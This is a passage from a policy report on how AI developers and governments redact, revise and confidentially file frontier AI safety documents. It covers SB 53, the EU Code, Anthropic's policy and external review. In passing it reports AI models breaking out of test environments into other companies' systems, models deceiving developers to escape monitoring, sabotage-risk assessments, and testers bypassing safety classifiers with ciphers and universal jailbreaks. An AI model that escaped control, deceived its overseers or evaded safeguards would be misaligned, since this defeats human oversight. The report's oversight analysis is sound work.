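Contesting a restriction would be difficult, though, because a commenter arguing that the hazard doesn't justify it couldn't read the template that describes the hazard. The new committee could read it, so her challenge would mainly be a request for a second opinion. Navaie's two descriptions of the log also differ. Only the fuller one includes the reason for the restriction and who may see the material, and a commenter would need to know both.

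Navaie doesn't say how the members should settle a disagreement. The H5N1 vote suggests that they will disagree, and the lead researcher, who sits on the small committee, has a stake in the outcome. Publishing the vote and a short dissent would help. The log can also create an attention hazard, because an attacker can infer from an entry such as "results by step, biology" that the developer found something. Broader categories would reduce this problem but make the log less useful to critics.

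The template has no question about countermeasures. Its third part covers whether the developer can make the disclosure safer, but not whether anyone can reduce the underlying danger. A sixth part could cover whether the flaw can be fixed, by whom, and how soon, which would often determine the review date.

Nobody has shown that the procedure works. Navaie calls the wider code a well-specified proposal, "not a validated intervention", and has tested only how consistently people can score papers against it. In a pilot sample of ten AI alignment papers, none cited an independent replication, audit or outside attempt to break its main claim. One person coded the sample, which is far too small for a reliable rate, but it suggests the field has little practice with the independent review such committees would need.

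### Publishing the structure of a risk estimate

A committee may also be able to release part of an analysis and withhold the rest. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop with 22 experts on estimating catastrophic risks from AI. A risk model maps how a hazard could lead to harm. Its structure is the steps and how they depend on each other, and its parameters are the numerical values, such as the chance that a novice completes a given step. Participants suggested that the structure may often be more useful to share, because the values can be more sensitive and apply less well in other settings.

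A commenter could find a serious error from the structure alone, without seeing any probabilities. Suppose an attack has four steps, all of which must succeed. A developer assumes that its AI model doubles the chance of success at one step and changes nothing at the others, so the chance of the whole attack doubles. The commenter objects that a model good enough to help with one step will probably help with all of them. If it doubles the chance at each step, the chance of the whole attack rises sixteenfold (2 × 2 × 2 × 2). Such an error is realistic, since Jackson and colleagues note that capabilities tend to improve together and that risk models handle this poorly.

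This was an untested suggestion from a workshop discussion, and participants also wanted to reserve some structural components for trusted technical bodies. The reason for caution is clearest in biology, where a detailed map of the steps could itself be the attention hazard, while a single probability might be harmless. A developer could instead publish a coarse map showing the number of steps, which ones depend on each other, and roughly where the AI model might help.

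Commenters would still need some information about the withheld numbers to judge the conclusion. Jackson and colleagues warn that when data are scarce, small changes in the assumptions can produce large differences in the result. A developer could publish a sensitivity analysis, which shows how far a value would have to move before the conclusion changed. If a slightly higher estimate for one step would overturn the finding that a model is safe to release, commenters should know that, even if they can't know which step it is.

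## Redaction in published AI safety documents

Three US states have passed laws that let frontier developers redact the safety documents they must publish, and a voluntary EU code similarly allows redaction. None of these rules requires a draft or a comment period. But they are the first attempts to settle what a company owes readers when it removes a passage, which any comment procedure would also have to settle.

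### The clause that three states share

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) took effect on January 1, 2026. It defines a frontier developer as a company that trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and requires each one to publish a transparency report by the day it releases a new model. Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework, and their transparency reports must summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part.

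The developer may redact any document it publishes for these purposes, on three conditions:

- The redaction is "necessary" to protect the developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity, public safety or US national security, or to comply with another law.
- The published version describes the "character and justification" of the redaction, as far as the reason for secrecy permits.
- The developer keeps the unredacted information for five years.

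The developer decides whether its own redactions meet these conditions. No California official reviews them before publication, whereas the European Medicines Agency reviews redactions in drug companies' reports. The act gives readers no way to appeal against a redaction. A transparency report must give people a way to contact the developer, but the act doesn't require the developer to reply.

The Attorney General can sue for up to $1 million per violation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. That is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year. SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The ban might cover a report whose redactions reversed its meaning, but it exempts statements made reasonably and in good faith. Employees are probably the most useful check, because some of them will have read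 the full text. SB 53 protects certain employees who tell the Attorney General that their company has broken the law.

An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required yearly audits by independent assessors. Governor Newsom vetoed it, and the legislature left the audits out of SB 53. The legislature also dropped requirements to disclose testing, according to the Future of Privacy Forum.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Its original version let a developer publish its safety protocol with "appropriate redactions" and required the developer to keep an unredacted copy for as long as the model was deployed, plus five years (Counsel Stack, *Transparency requirements regarding frontier model training and use*). In March 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul signed amendments that created an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to handle new reporting duties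 (MLex, 2026). The amended clause allows redactions on the same grounds as California's, requires developers to explain them in the same way, and sets a flat five-year retention period (Public.Law, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421*, 2026).

Neither state's clause specifies when the shorter, five-year period begins. If it runs from publication, a developer could delete the full text of a risk assessment while customers were still using the model, and someone investigating an accident in the sixth year would have only the redacted version.

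The New York State Senate's *Transparency requirements* (2026) makes large developers describe "in detail" how they handle each topic in their frameworks, whereas California requires only a description. A more detailed framework would give commenters more information even after some redaction.

Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the three state laws are substantially harmonized, and the Illinois duties to publish a framework and undergo audits begin on January 1, 2028. The Senate-passed version, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, repeats California's redaction clause almost word for word. Its main addition is a yearly audit by a third party, who may read the unredacted version of everything the developer published under the act. Because the audit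 covers compliance with the whole section that contains the redaction clause, the auditor should be able to report unnecessary redactions.

The developer may also redact the audit report. According to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, the developer must post the redacted report and a summary of the findings within 30 days, and send the redacted report to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency. It must keep the full report for as long as the model is deployed, plus five years. Under the Senate's text, the developer can leave the redactions in place even when the Attorney General asks to see the report.

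McDermott's examples of failures that could bring a fine include not publishing a required document and making a prohibited misleading statement, but not unjustified redaction. To fine a developer for redacting too much, the state would probably have to argue that the developer had in effect failed to publish the document.

### The EU's published summaries

Companies can voluntarily sign the EU's 2025 General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as a recognised way to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act. Signatories with the most capable models write a safety framework and a report on each model for the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models.

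Signatories publish only summarised versions of these documents, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce large-scale risks. They may remove anything that would weaken their safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. They don't have to mark or explain what they removed, and marks would be of little use in a summary, which already omits most of the text. They must keep the underlying documentation for at least ten years after the model goes on the market.

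European readers therefore get less explanation than Californian ones, but the EU's AI Office holds a fuller text. It receives each framework update within five business days, according to *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026). California officials also receive some confidential filings on narrower subjects.

### Anthropic's voluntary rules

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months and redacts it under its own rules. Section 3.5 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, July 8, 2026) lists four reasons for redaction: legal compliance, intellectual property, public safety and personal privacy. The reasons "include but are not limited to" these. Legal compliance covers contracts with third parties, so Anthropic can create a reason to redact by signing a contract that promises secrecy. California's clause doesn't recognise third-party contracts as a ground in themselves.

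Anthropic's rule on marking redactions is stricter than California's. The company commits to disclosing that each redaction exists, while a developer in California has to describe a redaction only as far as its reason for secrecy allows. That developer might argue that admitting to a gap would itself reveal too much, as the Navy did about the weapons at West Loch. Anthropic's rule is looser on explaining redactions, because the company only "aims" to give a brief justification and warns that this will often be very high-level.

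The state clauses may not cover Risk Reports. They apply to documents that a developer publishes to comply with the statute, and Anthropic uses separate documents for legal duties that its policy doesn't cover. If the clauses don't apply, readers of a Risk Report have only Anthropic's own rules to rely on.

Anthropic's definition of a "significantly redacted" report is close to the competent-reader test. A report qualifies if its redactions omit information that a reasonable external safety researcher would consider important for judging the overall risk, and if the omission is serious enough that someone reading only the public version could not meaningfully assess whether they agree with the conclusions.

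Anthropic must complete a full external review of a significantly redacted report only if the report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses its threshold for automating AI research. A model crosses that threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress has doubled in speed, probably because of automation. If a model gave real help with a biological weapon but did not cross this threshold, Anthropic could redact the decisive test result without having to commission a review. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, could still ask for one.

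Four parties can decide that a report meets the definition: the company's responsible scaling officer, its chief executive, its board and the trust. At least 200 employees receive the unredacted report, and they can object if they think too much has been removed from the public version. The state laws have no equivalent, but everyone who can apply the definition works for Anthropic or helps to govern it. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz complained about a similar feature of version 3.0, under which Anthropic undertakes to make a strong argument that its models are safe and also decides whether the argument is strong.

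### Gaps with no mark

Nobody seems to have counted the redactions in developers' safety documents, so it is hard to tell how often companies redact them or which reasons they cite most. Anthropic's policy lists training methods and the organisations it works with as examples of what its Risk Reports leave out.

Most of the gaps that outside critics have documented, such as OpenAI's missing expert score for ProtocolQA, are omissions rather than redactions. Critics noticed them because they knew what a complete report would contain.

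Redaction rules don't cover a gap like this. A developer that leaves a number out of its report from the start hasn't redacted anything, so it doesn't have to give a reason or keep the number for five years. California also requires only "summaries" of risk assessments and their results, which always leave things out. A company lawyer will probably prefer omitting information to redacting it. The redaction clause may even make documents less candid, because it imposes duties only on companies that mark their omissions.

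Anthropic's definition has the same weakness, since it counts only what the company took out of a report and ignores what nobody put in.

A statute could list what developers must report for every dangerous-capability test, including the number of questions, the scores and a comparison with human performance. Anyone could then see when an item was missing, and a developer that wanted to withhold one would have to redact it openly or break the rule. The STREAM checklist could serve as a first draft of the list.

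### Reasons that readers cannot contest

A marked redaction can still leave a reader with nothing to dispute. For example, the notice "Passage removed to protect public safety" in a draft statement gives a permitted reason for the redaction but does not indicate what kind of material is missing.

If the notice reads "One figure removed, the success rate of novices without the model; public safety," it doesn't reveal how to make a weapon, but it gives a commenter enough detail to object. The commenter could argue that a rate measured without the model gives an attacker no information about the model, and that readers need the rate to judge how much the model helps.

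It is unclear whether the first notice would satisfy SB 53. The law requires a developer to describe the "character" of a redaction as well as its justification, which suggests a notice closer to the second. But the developer has to do this only as far as the reason for secrecy permits, so it could argue for saying less, and only the Attorney General is likely to challenge that argument. Companies have a motive to write vague notices, since precise ones are easier to dispute.

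Some vagueness is legitimate because a precise redaction notice can draw attention to hazardous information. The developer could describe such a redaction less precisely and still be specific about the others. Using the same wording for every redaction in a document suggests that nobody considered them individually.

### Removing the figure that a conclusion rests on

Even a small, marked and honestly explained redaction can make a conclusion impossible to check. Ho and Berg could question the threshold in the Claude Opus 4 trial, a fivefold improvement, only because Anthropic had published the score of the internet-only group. Without that score, the threshold would have looked demanding but ordinary, and nobody outside the company could have noticed that a model might be unable to reach it.

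The state clauses would allow such a redaction if it was necessary to protect one of the listed interests. The question of whether the remaining text still supports the conclusion comes up only if someone argues that the document has become misleading. Anthropic's definition covers this question, but only as a trigger for review.

A legislature could add a condition on public safety claims, similar to the rule that Vishwarupe and colleagues propose for research papers. A developer could not base such a claim on a withheld figure unless an external reviewer had seen the figure and confirmed that it supported the claim.

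### Silent Revision

Commenters also need to know which promises the model is judged against. A developer normally uses the thresholds in its own safety framework. If it loosens a threshold between two models, the second can pass a test it would have failed under the old threshold, even if nothing in the statement is redacted.

Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, measured how often a developer's own account of a revision would alert a reader to such changes. The study collected the public versions of the safety frameworks of twelve developers. It then compared consecutive versions in twelve revisions by seven companies, as follows:

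1. Split the older version into commitments, meaning statements in which the company binds itself to a practice, whether with "must" or only with "may".
2. Find each commitment in the newer version and record whether it stayed the same, became stronger or weaker, disappeared, or moved to another document. Record new commitments as well.
3. Keep only the material changes. These alter a commitment's scope, its threshold, who must act, how strong the obligation is, what the company will disclose, or what happens when a model crosses a line.
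4. Read the company's changelog or announcement and ask whether someone who saw nothing else would learn that this commitment had changed in this direction.

Eight of the twelve revisions came with an account of what had changed. Zhu counted a change as announced if the account gave its direction and substance, as partly announced if the account mentioned the commitment or its general class without the direction or substance, and as silent if the account didn't identify the change even in general terms.

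| Revision | Material changes | Announced | Partly announced | Silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 35 | 32 | 12 |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 28 | 31 | 27 |
| OpenAI, Beta to 2 | 42 | 18 | 14 | 10 |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 8 | 11 | 13 |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 14 | 10 | 3 |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 27 | 20 | 34 |
| Microsoft, first version to 2026 | 21 | 3 | 5 | 13 |
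| Naver, 2024 to 2.0 | 24 | 7 | 11 | 6 |
| Total | 392 | 140 | 134 | 118 |

The strict "silent revision rate" counts partly announced changes as silent, so it is (118 + 134) / 392, or 64%. The lenient rate does not, so it is 118 / 392, or 30%. The other four revisions were all by xAI, which published no account of them. They contained 88 material changes, and counting these as silent too would raise the strict rate to about 71%.

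In its first framework, OpenAI committed to "continue to enable external research and government access" to its models. The next version had only a discretionary clause on outside evaluation, and none of the twelve items in its changelog mentioned the change. Google DeepMind had defined one threshold as AI progress accelerating substantially, "e.g. 2x", from 2020–2024 rates. It replaced this with "historical rates" and announced that it had sharpened its definitions. Microsoft changed how often it would discuss improvements to its framework from every six months to at least every twelve, and described this as "adjusting the update cadence". Meta, by contrast, stated plainly that its measure for high-risk models had changed from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations".

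Companies also made 42 material changes to what they had committed to publish about their evaluations, and 69% of these changes were silent by the strict measure. A company can therefore reduce what future commenters will see without most readers noticing.

About 75% of the changes to existing commitments weakened them, removed them or moved them elsewhere. On the strict measure, 70% of these were silent, compared with 52% of the changes that strengthened a commitment. Zhu suggests that companies announce additions more readily than loosened commitments, but doesn't claim that this is deliberate. On the lenient measure the rates are close, at 33% and 30%. Companies seem to mention both kinds of change about equally often, but to be vaguer about the direction when a commitment gets weaker.

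The numbers depend heavily on who decides what counts as an announcement. Claude models did the first round of coding, and Zhu reviewed the disputed cases. No other person coded the material independently. Two other Claude models recoded a sample and agreed only moderately with Zhu on how to sort changes into the three categories. Revisions to the coding lowered the lenient rate from 53% to 30% and the strict rate from 67% to 64%. Counting by framework section instead of by individual commitment gives a strict rate of 49%. The results reasonably support the conclusion that the companies' accounts leave a large share of changes unclear, but 64% is a rough estimate. Anthropic makes the Claude models and is one of the companies in the study, though its own results were not especially favorable.

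A silent revision hides less than a redaction because both versions are usually public and readers can compare them. But comparison isn't always possible. Companies replaced nine files without changing the version label, and Meta's replacement included two material changes, one of which narrowed its framework from models that match or exceed the most capable ones to only those that exceed them. Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework lists four versions in its changelog, but the company had withdrawn the first three from the portal that hosted them. SB 53's publication rules don't require developers to keep old versions online.

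California requires a developer that makes a material change to its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The EU Code asks for a changelog explaining how and why the framework changed. A general explanation can satisfy either rule without identifying which commitments changed. Among the eight revisions in the table, the strict rate was 60% for the three before SB 53 took effect and 67% for the five after. Eight revisions are too few to show whether the law had any effect, but the rates show no improvement.

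Zhu proposes that developers list every material change and state whether it strengthens or weakens their commitments. According to the study, a redline, which is a copy with every edit marked, would satisfy this duty. Anthropic has published redlines for five of its revisions, but not for its largest, from version 2.2 to 3.0. In the one redlined revision that Zhu traced, the redline marked all five material changes, while Anthropic's written summaries left two of them unclear. The redline didn't show whether those two changes strengthened or weakened the commitments, so a list of changes would still be useful beside it.

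An AI impact statement would need a list of the changes between its draft and final versions. Someone who criticised a threshold in the draft should be able to see at once whether the developer raised, lowered or kept it. The list should also cover redactions, because a commenter may have used a passage that was public in the draft but blacked out in the final version.

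## Confidential annexes filed with governments

A developer can show officials information that it won't publish. A classified annex under NEPA similarly keeps information from the public, but it stays within the government, and the agency that writes it also makes the decision. An AI developer's filing goes from a private company to a public agency, so its value depends on what the company has to send and what the agency does with it.

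### California's summaries of internal use

AI companies often use their newest models internally before selling them. Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the large developers that publish safety frameworks must also send the state's disaster agency, the Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES), a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from this internal use. Catastrophic risk here means the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. A model that escapes its developer's control could cause such an incident.

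A summary goes through these steps:

1. The developer assesses the risk by the methods in its own safety framework.
2. It files a summary every three months, or on another "reasonable schedule" that it chooses and reports to Cal OES in writing. The filing goes through a secure portal, according to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*.
3. Cal OES limits access to staff with a specific need to know.

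The act sets no further steps for the summaries. Cal OES must review developers' reports of critical safety incidents, but it has no such duty for the summaries. Cal OES and the Attorney General may also send incident reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government and other state agencies, but the act doesn't mention sending them the summaries. The Attorney General would presumably need to read a summary to decide whether it complied.

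The public learns almost nothing from these summaries, which are exempt from California's Public Records Act. From 2027 Cal OES will produce a yearly report on critical safety incidents, but Johnson (2025) points out that it will be anonymised, so readers won't know which models were involved. The report won't include the summaries. A resident therefore can't find out from the state whether a company filed one, which model it covered, or whether it worried anyone.

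Earlier versions of California's SB 53 would have made companies publish their internal-use assessments. The bill's sponsors replaced this requirement with confidential summaries to meet opponents' concerns, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). The Legislature justified the secrecy on the grounds that disclosure could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. That may be true of some passages, but the exemption covers every summary in full.

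The act also leaves "internal use" undefined, according to Inside Global Tech's *California Governor Signs Landmark AI Safety Legislation* (2025). Much of the research literature counts a model as internally deployed only if nobody outside the company can use it. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) rejects that definition because a model sold to the public may also be writing its successor's training code. The paper would count any model that does such work inside the company. A developer using the narrower definition could leave a model it sells to the public out of the summary.

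Incidents are reported through a separate channel, which has a high threshold. In the summer of 2026, models from OpenAI and Anthropic broke out of their test environments and into other companies' systems. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that advocates want a lower threshold to cover such cases, because the law mostly requires reports only when there is death, injury or a catastrophe. One category, for a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, does not have that condition, but it excludes tests designed to provoke the behaviour and applies only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk.

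OpenAI has asked for changes and wants developers to monitor models in training and testing for conduct that could breach a third party's security, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. On November 18, 2026, Governor Newsom released recommendations for wider incident reporting, state baseline standards, and independent testing throughout a model's development (Random Lengths News, *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards*, 2026). The recommendations would need legislation and don't appear to include publishing the internal-use summaries.

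### The EU's model report

Signatories of the EU's Code of Practice send the AI Office a report on each model before putting it on the market, according to BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The report sets out which large-scale risks the company identified, how it analysed them and what it did to reduce them. Charnock and colleagues add that it must describe how the company has used the model and expects to use it, including to develop or evaluate other models. The AI Office therefore receives an account of internal use as well as evidence about release, whereas California collects only a summary about internal use.

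Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the AI Office handles these filings according to Article 78 of the AI Act. That article requires the Commission, national authorities and anyone else who applies the act to protect trade secrets and security interests. Officials may request only the data they strictly need, and must delete it when they no longer need it. They can still warn one another about dangers. The Commission may share confidential information with regulators outside the EU that have signed a suitable confidentiality agreement.

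Citizens can request documents from the Commission under the EU's general access rules. These rules protect commercial interests unless an overriding public interest favours disclosure, an exception that California's exemption doesn't include. It is unclear how the Commission would answer a request for a model report. Unless it releases the report, the public gets only the summarised version described earlier, and only when the Code calls for one.

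The AI Office can enforce the legal duties behind the Code from 2026 for new models and from 2027 for those already on the market, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025).

### The abandoned US rule and the testing institutes

In October 2023 President Biden used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law, to order companies building the most powerful AI models to report to the US government. In September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule that would have made the reports quarterly. Companies planning to train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations would have had to describe the training, their protections against theft and the results of their safety tests. The public could comment on the proposed rule but would not have seen the reports, because the Act generally forbids officials to publish such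 information if the company asks for confidentiality.

The bureau had not finished the rule on January 20, 2025, when President Trump revoked the Biden order that the rule was meant to carry out.

Federal testing before release has continued on a voluntary basis. OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with the US AI Safety Institute in August 2024, and the institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) the following year. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) also tests models before release and has no regulation to enforce. Officials at both run their own tests, so they don't depend entirely on the developer's account.

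The institutes report their findings first to the developer. In late 2024 the two institutes jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release and published reports on both. But no general rule requires them to publish, and system cards often include only a short passage about the government's tests. A commenter might therefore never learn whether the institutes disagreed with the developer's conclusion.

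### Two proposals for dividing the facts

Governments also have to decide what to tell each other. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, considers the network of national AI safety institutes that first met in 2024. The proposal asks whether a piece of information is proprietary, and whether a leak would help someone build more capable models or misuse existing ones. The answers sort the information into three groups:

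- Institutes should share standards for testing and risk management, definitions of an incident, and testing software by default.
- They should decide case by case on detailed test methods, risk forecasts, and test results once a model is on the market.
- They should not share test results from before release, access to unreleased models, or companies' secrets with the whole network, though they might share them with one trusted ally.

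Thurnherr worries that companies will stop cooperating if their results are shared too widely, and that leaked results could show attackers which lines of work are promising. The first worry matters less where a law compels disclosure, and Thurnherr expects the groups to need frequent revision. But the proposal would withhold from most governments the results that could still affect a release. An institute in a country without its own leading AI companies would know little more than the public, although the country's citizens might use the model too.

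Charnock and colleagues take up the division between the public and officials. They propose a general public report on internal models and a more detailed private one for regulators or trusted evaluators, every 90 days or sooner if a developer's use changes significantly. Their suggestions sort roughly as follows:

| Subject | Suitable for the public | Better kept for officials or evaluators |
|---|---|---|
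| Capabilities | Scores on public tests; broad differences from the models on sale | Detailed shares of computing power; links to other models, until a short delay has passed |
| Use | General kinds of task, such as coding or making training data | The exact processes involved and how long models work unsupervised |
| Safeguards | Training methods meant to make the model behave well; monitoring in outline | Designs of particular monitors and filters |
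| Governance | Procedures for reporting and escalating problems | Which employees have access; details of audits |

For now they would let each developer decide where a given fact belongs, though developers have the strongest interest in the outcome. For example, they ask developers to report what share of the changes to their training systems a human expert reviews, and list this among their four highest priorities. But in an appendix they suggest that the figure may belong in private summaries, since it could reveal gaps in oversight and raise safety concerns.

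An outside attacker would gain little from a single percentage, and a rival would learn little from it about how to train a model. The main harm from publishing it would probably be embarrassment. A legislature that adopted the two-report design would do better to decide for itself which items belong on the public list and make developers justify withholding any of them.

### Whether officials can use what they receive

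Officials need time and expertise to find a flaw in a filing. The independent experts who led the drafting of the EU Code's safety chapter doubted in 2025 that the AI Office had enough of either. They wanted its AI safety unit to grow to 100 people and the whole AI Act team to 200. They wrote that existing staff constantly faced urgent deadlines and that nobody was assigned to follow developments at the frontier. They had assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would file, but warned that the law's computing threshold could soon cover hundreds of models. The office may have grown since then, but it also has more models to read about.

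California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) has no standard for judging a summary because, as the Assembly committee noted, the bill sets no particular standards for disclosures. It only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage the risk, so an official might find a summary thin but be unable to call it a violation.

A government archive can also leak. It would hold several companies' descriptions of weaknesses in their controls, so one break-in could expose what would otherwise take several. In December 2020 the European Medicines Agency disclosed that hackers had breached its systems. Documents from Pfizer and BioNTech's application for a COVID-19 vaccine later appeared online, and the agency found that someone had altered some of them before posting. Both AI regimes require officials to protect what they receive, but the medicines agency had similar duties when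 it was hacked. California reduces the damage a leak could do by collecting only summaries, but this gives its officials less to check.

Officials' deference to developers is harder to detect than a leak. An institute that tests models by invitation has a reason not to offend the company that invites it. Thurnherr notes that an agency without legal powers may not get the information it needs, and may not know what to ask for. Cal OES has statutory authority, but the developer still picks the reporting schedule and decides what a summary contains. Nobody seems to have measured how often officials accept a developer's analysis without challenge, and the secrecy of the filings would make this difficult to measure.

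Outsiders can't make up for these weaknesses, because they don't know what the developer argued. If a filing is confidential, a comparison like Righetti's of o1-preview with human experts would be made only if one of a few officials thought of it. Charnock and colleagues concede that a developer could understate its risks if nobody outside can check the report, but they think the incentive to mislead is weak because the written record could be used against the company later. SB 53's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk isn't limited to published statements, so it probably covers the summaries too. But that protection works only if someone with access to the record later has a reason to read it.

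In California, members of the public can confidentially report a critical safety incident through the same portal that developers use. Cal OES must review developers' reports but "may" review those from the public. An expert could use the portal to describe an incident, but she could not comment on a developer's assessment because she would not have seen it.

### The case for telling officials more in private

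Defenders of confidential filing argue that a company forced to publish will write less, or look less closely for problems. Mandatory publication would then eliminate the confidential version without producing a better public one. Charnock and colleagues make a similar argument, writing that reviewers who agree to keep their findings private can make developers less averse to scrutiny, and that pressure to publish can discourage a company from examining its own practices too closely.

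The best evidence on confidential disclosure to governments comes from two government institutes, CAISI and AISI. OpenAI and Anthropic gave them non-public versions of their classifiers, the filters that catch dangerous requests and answers. Government testers found ways around the filters, including disguising a request in a cipher and "universal jailbreaks", prompts that defeat the safeguards across many kinds of request. The companies used the findings to strengthen their filters. They probably would not have given the same material to the public.

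This shows that confidentiality can give officials better access to a safeguard, but the defenders need to show more than that. Both companies later described the work publicly, so the secrecy that mattered was largely temporary. They also volunteered for testing, which makes them a poor guide to what a reluctant company would write in a compulsory summary.

A fair test of confidential annexes would compare what a company tells officials with what it publishes on the same subject. Only people with access to both can make that comparison, and none has been published for SB 53's summaries or the EU's reports. Some of the information that defenders of confidentiality want to protect is already public. Anthropic published test results showing a leap in its Mythos model's hacking ability before releasing the model, and OpenAI has described how it monitors its internal coding agents.

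The political argument for confidentiality is stronger. SB 53's sponsors gave up public disclosure to reduce opposition, and without that concession there may have been no filings at all. Now that the filings exist, a legislature could still ask for a public version. Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers could base public reports on the confidential summaries they must already write, and redact the sensitive parts. This would take little extra work. Cal OES could also publish a list showing when each company filed, which models the filing covered and whether officials had asked for more.

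## Independent reviewers who read the unredacted document

Officials who read a developer's confidential filing seldom publish their assessment of it. An external reviewer reads similar material and publishes an opinion, so commenters who can't see a redacted test result can still learn from the reviewer whether it supports the developer's conclusion and whether the developer had a good reason to withhold it.

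An independent reviewer can do only part of what public comment does. With the full text, she will often find more errors in the evidence than a commenter could. But she lacks the local facts that a school might send in, and nobody has authorised her to accept a risk for other people.

### Section 3.6 of Anthropic's policy

Anthropic sets out rules for such reviews in section 3.6 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The company calls the practice an experiment, because no well-established organisations or procedures exist for it. A full review runs like this:

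1. Anthropic chooses one or more reviewers. They need experience with tests for dangerous capabilities, and particularly with the ways such tests can mislead. They also need reasons to be candid, so a team whose revenue and reputation depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies should not do the job.
2. Anthropic checks for conflicts of interest. The reviewing organisation can't have a financial interest in the company. Neither can the individual reviewers or their superiors, who also can't have close personal relationships with anyone who works there.
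3. Anthropic consults its board and gets the approval of its Long-Term Benefit Trust.
4. It sends the reviewers the Risk Report within a week of submitting it to the board and the trust.
5. It asks the reviewers to publish their comments within 30 days.

The trust's veto over reviewers is recent. Anthropic (2026) added it in version 3.2 of the policy, which took effect on April 29.

Reviewers see nearly everything in the report. Anthropic may remove only what the law forbids it to share or what it must withhold to protect its legal rights, such as the right to treat a document as confidential. It can't remove passages just because they are sensitive or might leak. It may divide the sections among reviewers by expertise, as long as at least one reviewer sees each section. That makes sense for a document that covers both biology and software, but it could mean that nobody outside the company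 reads the whole argument.

The reviewers assess whether the report contains enough information, how good its reasoning is, where they disagree with it, and how Anthropic could reduce the risks further. They also answer four questions about the redactions:

- **Scope:** what kind of material did Anthropic remove, and how much?
- **Justification:** does the reviewer agree with the reasons that Anthropic gave publicly?
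- **Balance:** do the redactions strike a reasonable balance between the company's legitimate interests and society's interest in transparency?
- **Materiality:** does any redaction bear on one of the reviewer's own disagreements with the report?

State redaction laws leave open the problem of vague labels on redacted passages. The justification question deals with it, because a reviewer can compare a label with the passage it replaced.

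The materiality question concerns only redactions connected with a disagreement. Suppose Anthropic redacts the main evidence for a claim, and the reviewer reads that evidence and finds the claim convincing. She could truthfully answer that no redaction was material, even though the public can't see the evidence it needs to check the claim. It would be better to ask whether any redaction removes evidence that the conclusion depends on.

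The review also comes late, because the report covers models already on sale, and Anthropic's chief executive and responsible scaling officer approve it before passing it to the board and the trust. Anthropic says it will try to have external reviews finished before the board and the trust do theirs, and that it may later require this. Even then, the review could influence the next model more easily than those already on sale.

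### Reports that don't trigger a review

Anthropic must carry out this process only for a "significantly redacted" report on a model past its threshold for automating AI research. Each of these conditions excludes some reports that outsiders would want checked:

| Situation | Does the policy require a review? |
|---|---|
| The model is past the threshold, and Anthropic redacts the decisive evidence | Yes |
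| The model is past the threshold, and the report is complete but badly argued | No |
| The model is below the threshold but gives real help with a biological weapon, and Anthropic redacts most of the biology section | No |
| Anthropic releases a much more capable model between two Risk Reports and publishes a separate analysis of it | No, because the rule covers only Risk Reports |

The third case matters most for hazardous findings. Anthropic singles out automated research because it could make every other danger develop very quickly. That may justify treating it as the most serious threshold, but it is a weak reason to make it the only one, since the biology section is where a developer has the best grounds for heavy redaction and readers can check the least. The same policy already defines two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, so Anthropic could add them to the trigger.

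The fourth case is the closest to an AI impact statement because the separate analysis covers one model at about the time of its release.

The trust can ask for a review of any Risk Report. It had not done so for the August 2026 report when Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, recommended that it at least do so next time.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports

Although its policy didn't require them, Anthropic has also invited reviews from METR, a non-profit that studies how well AI systems can work on their own and what dangers follow from that.

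The first review came out in October 2025, before section 3.6 existed. Anthropic had written a pilot report on "sabotage risk", the risk that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models would, on their own initiative, take harmful actions that contributed to a later catastrophe. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), the reviewers received the unredacted report, a draft critique by an internal Anthropic team, sample data from earlier tests, and written and spoken answers from staff. METR also gave Anthropic a checklist of assumptions that METR's assessment would depend on, and asked whether any employee had blown the whistle over the report. METR could not publish Anthropic's answers to the checklist.

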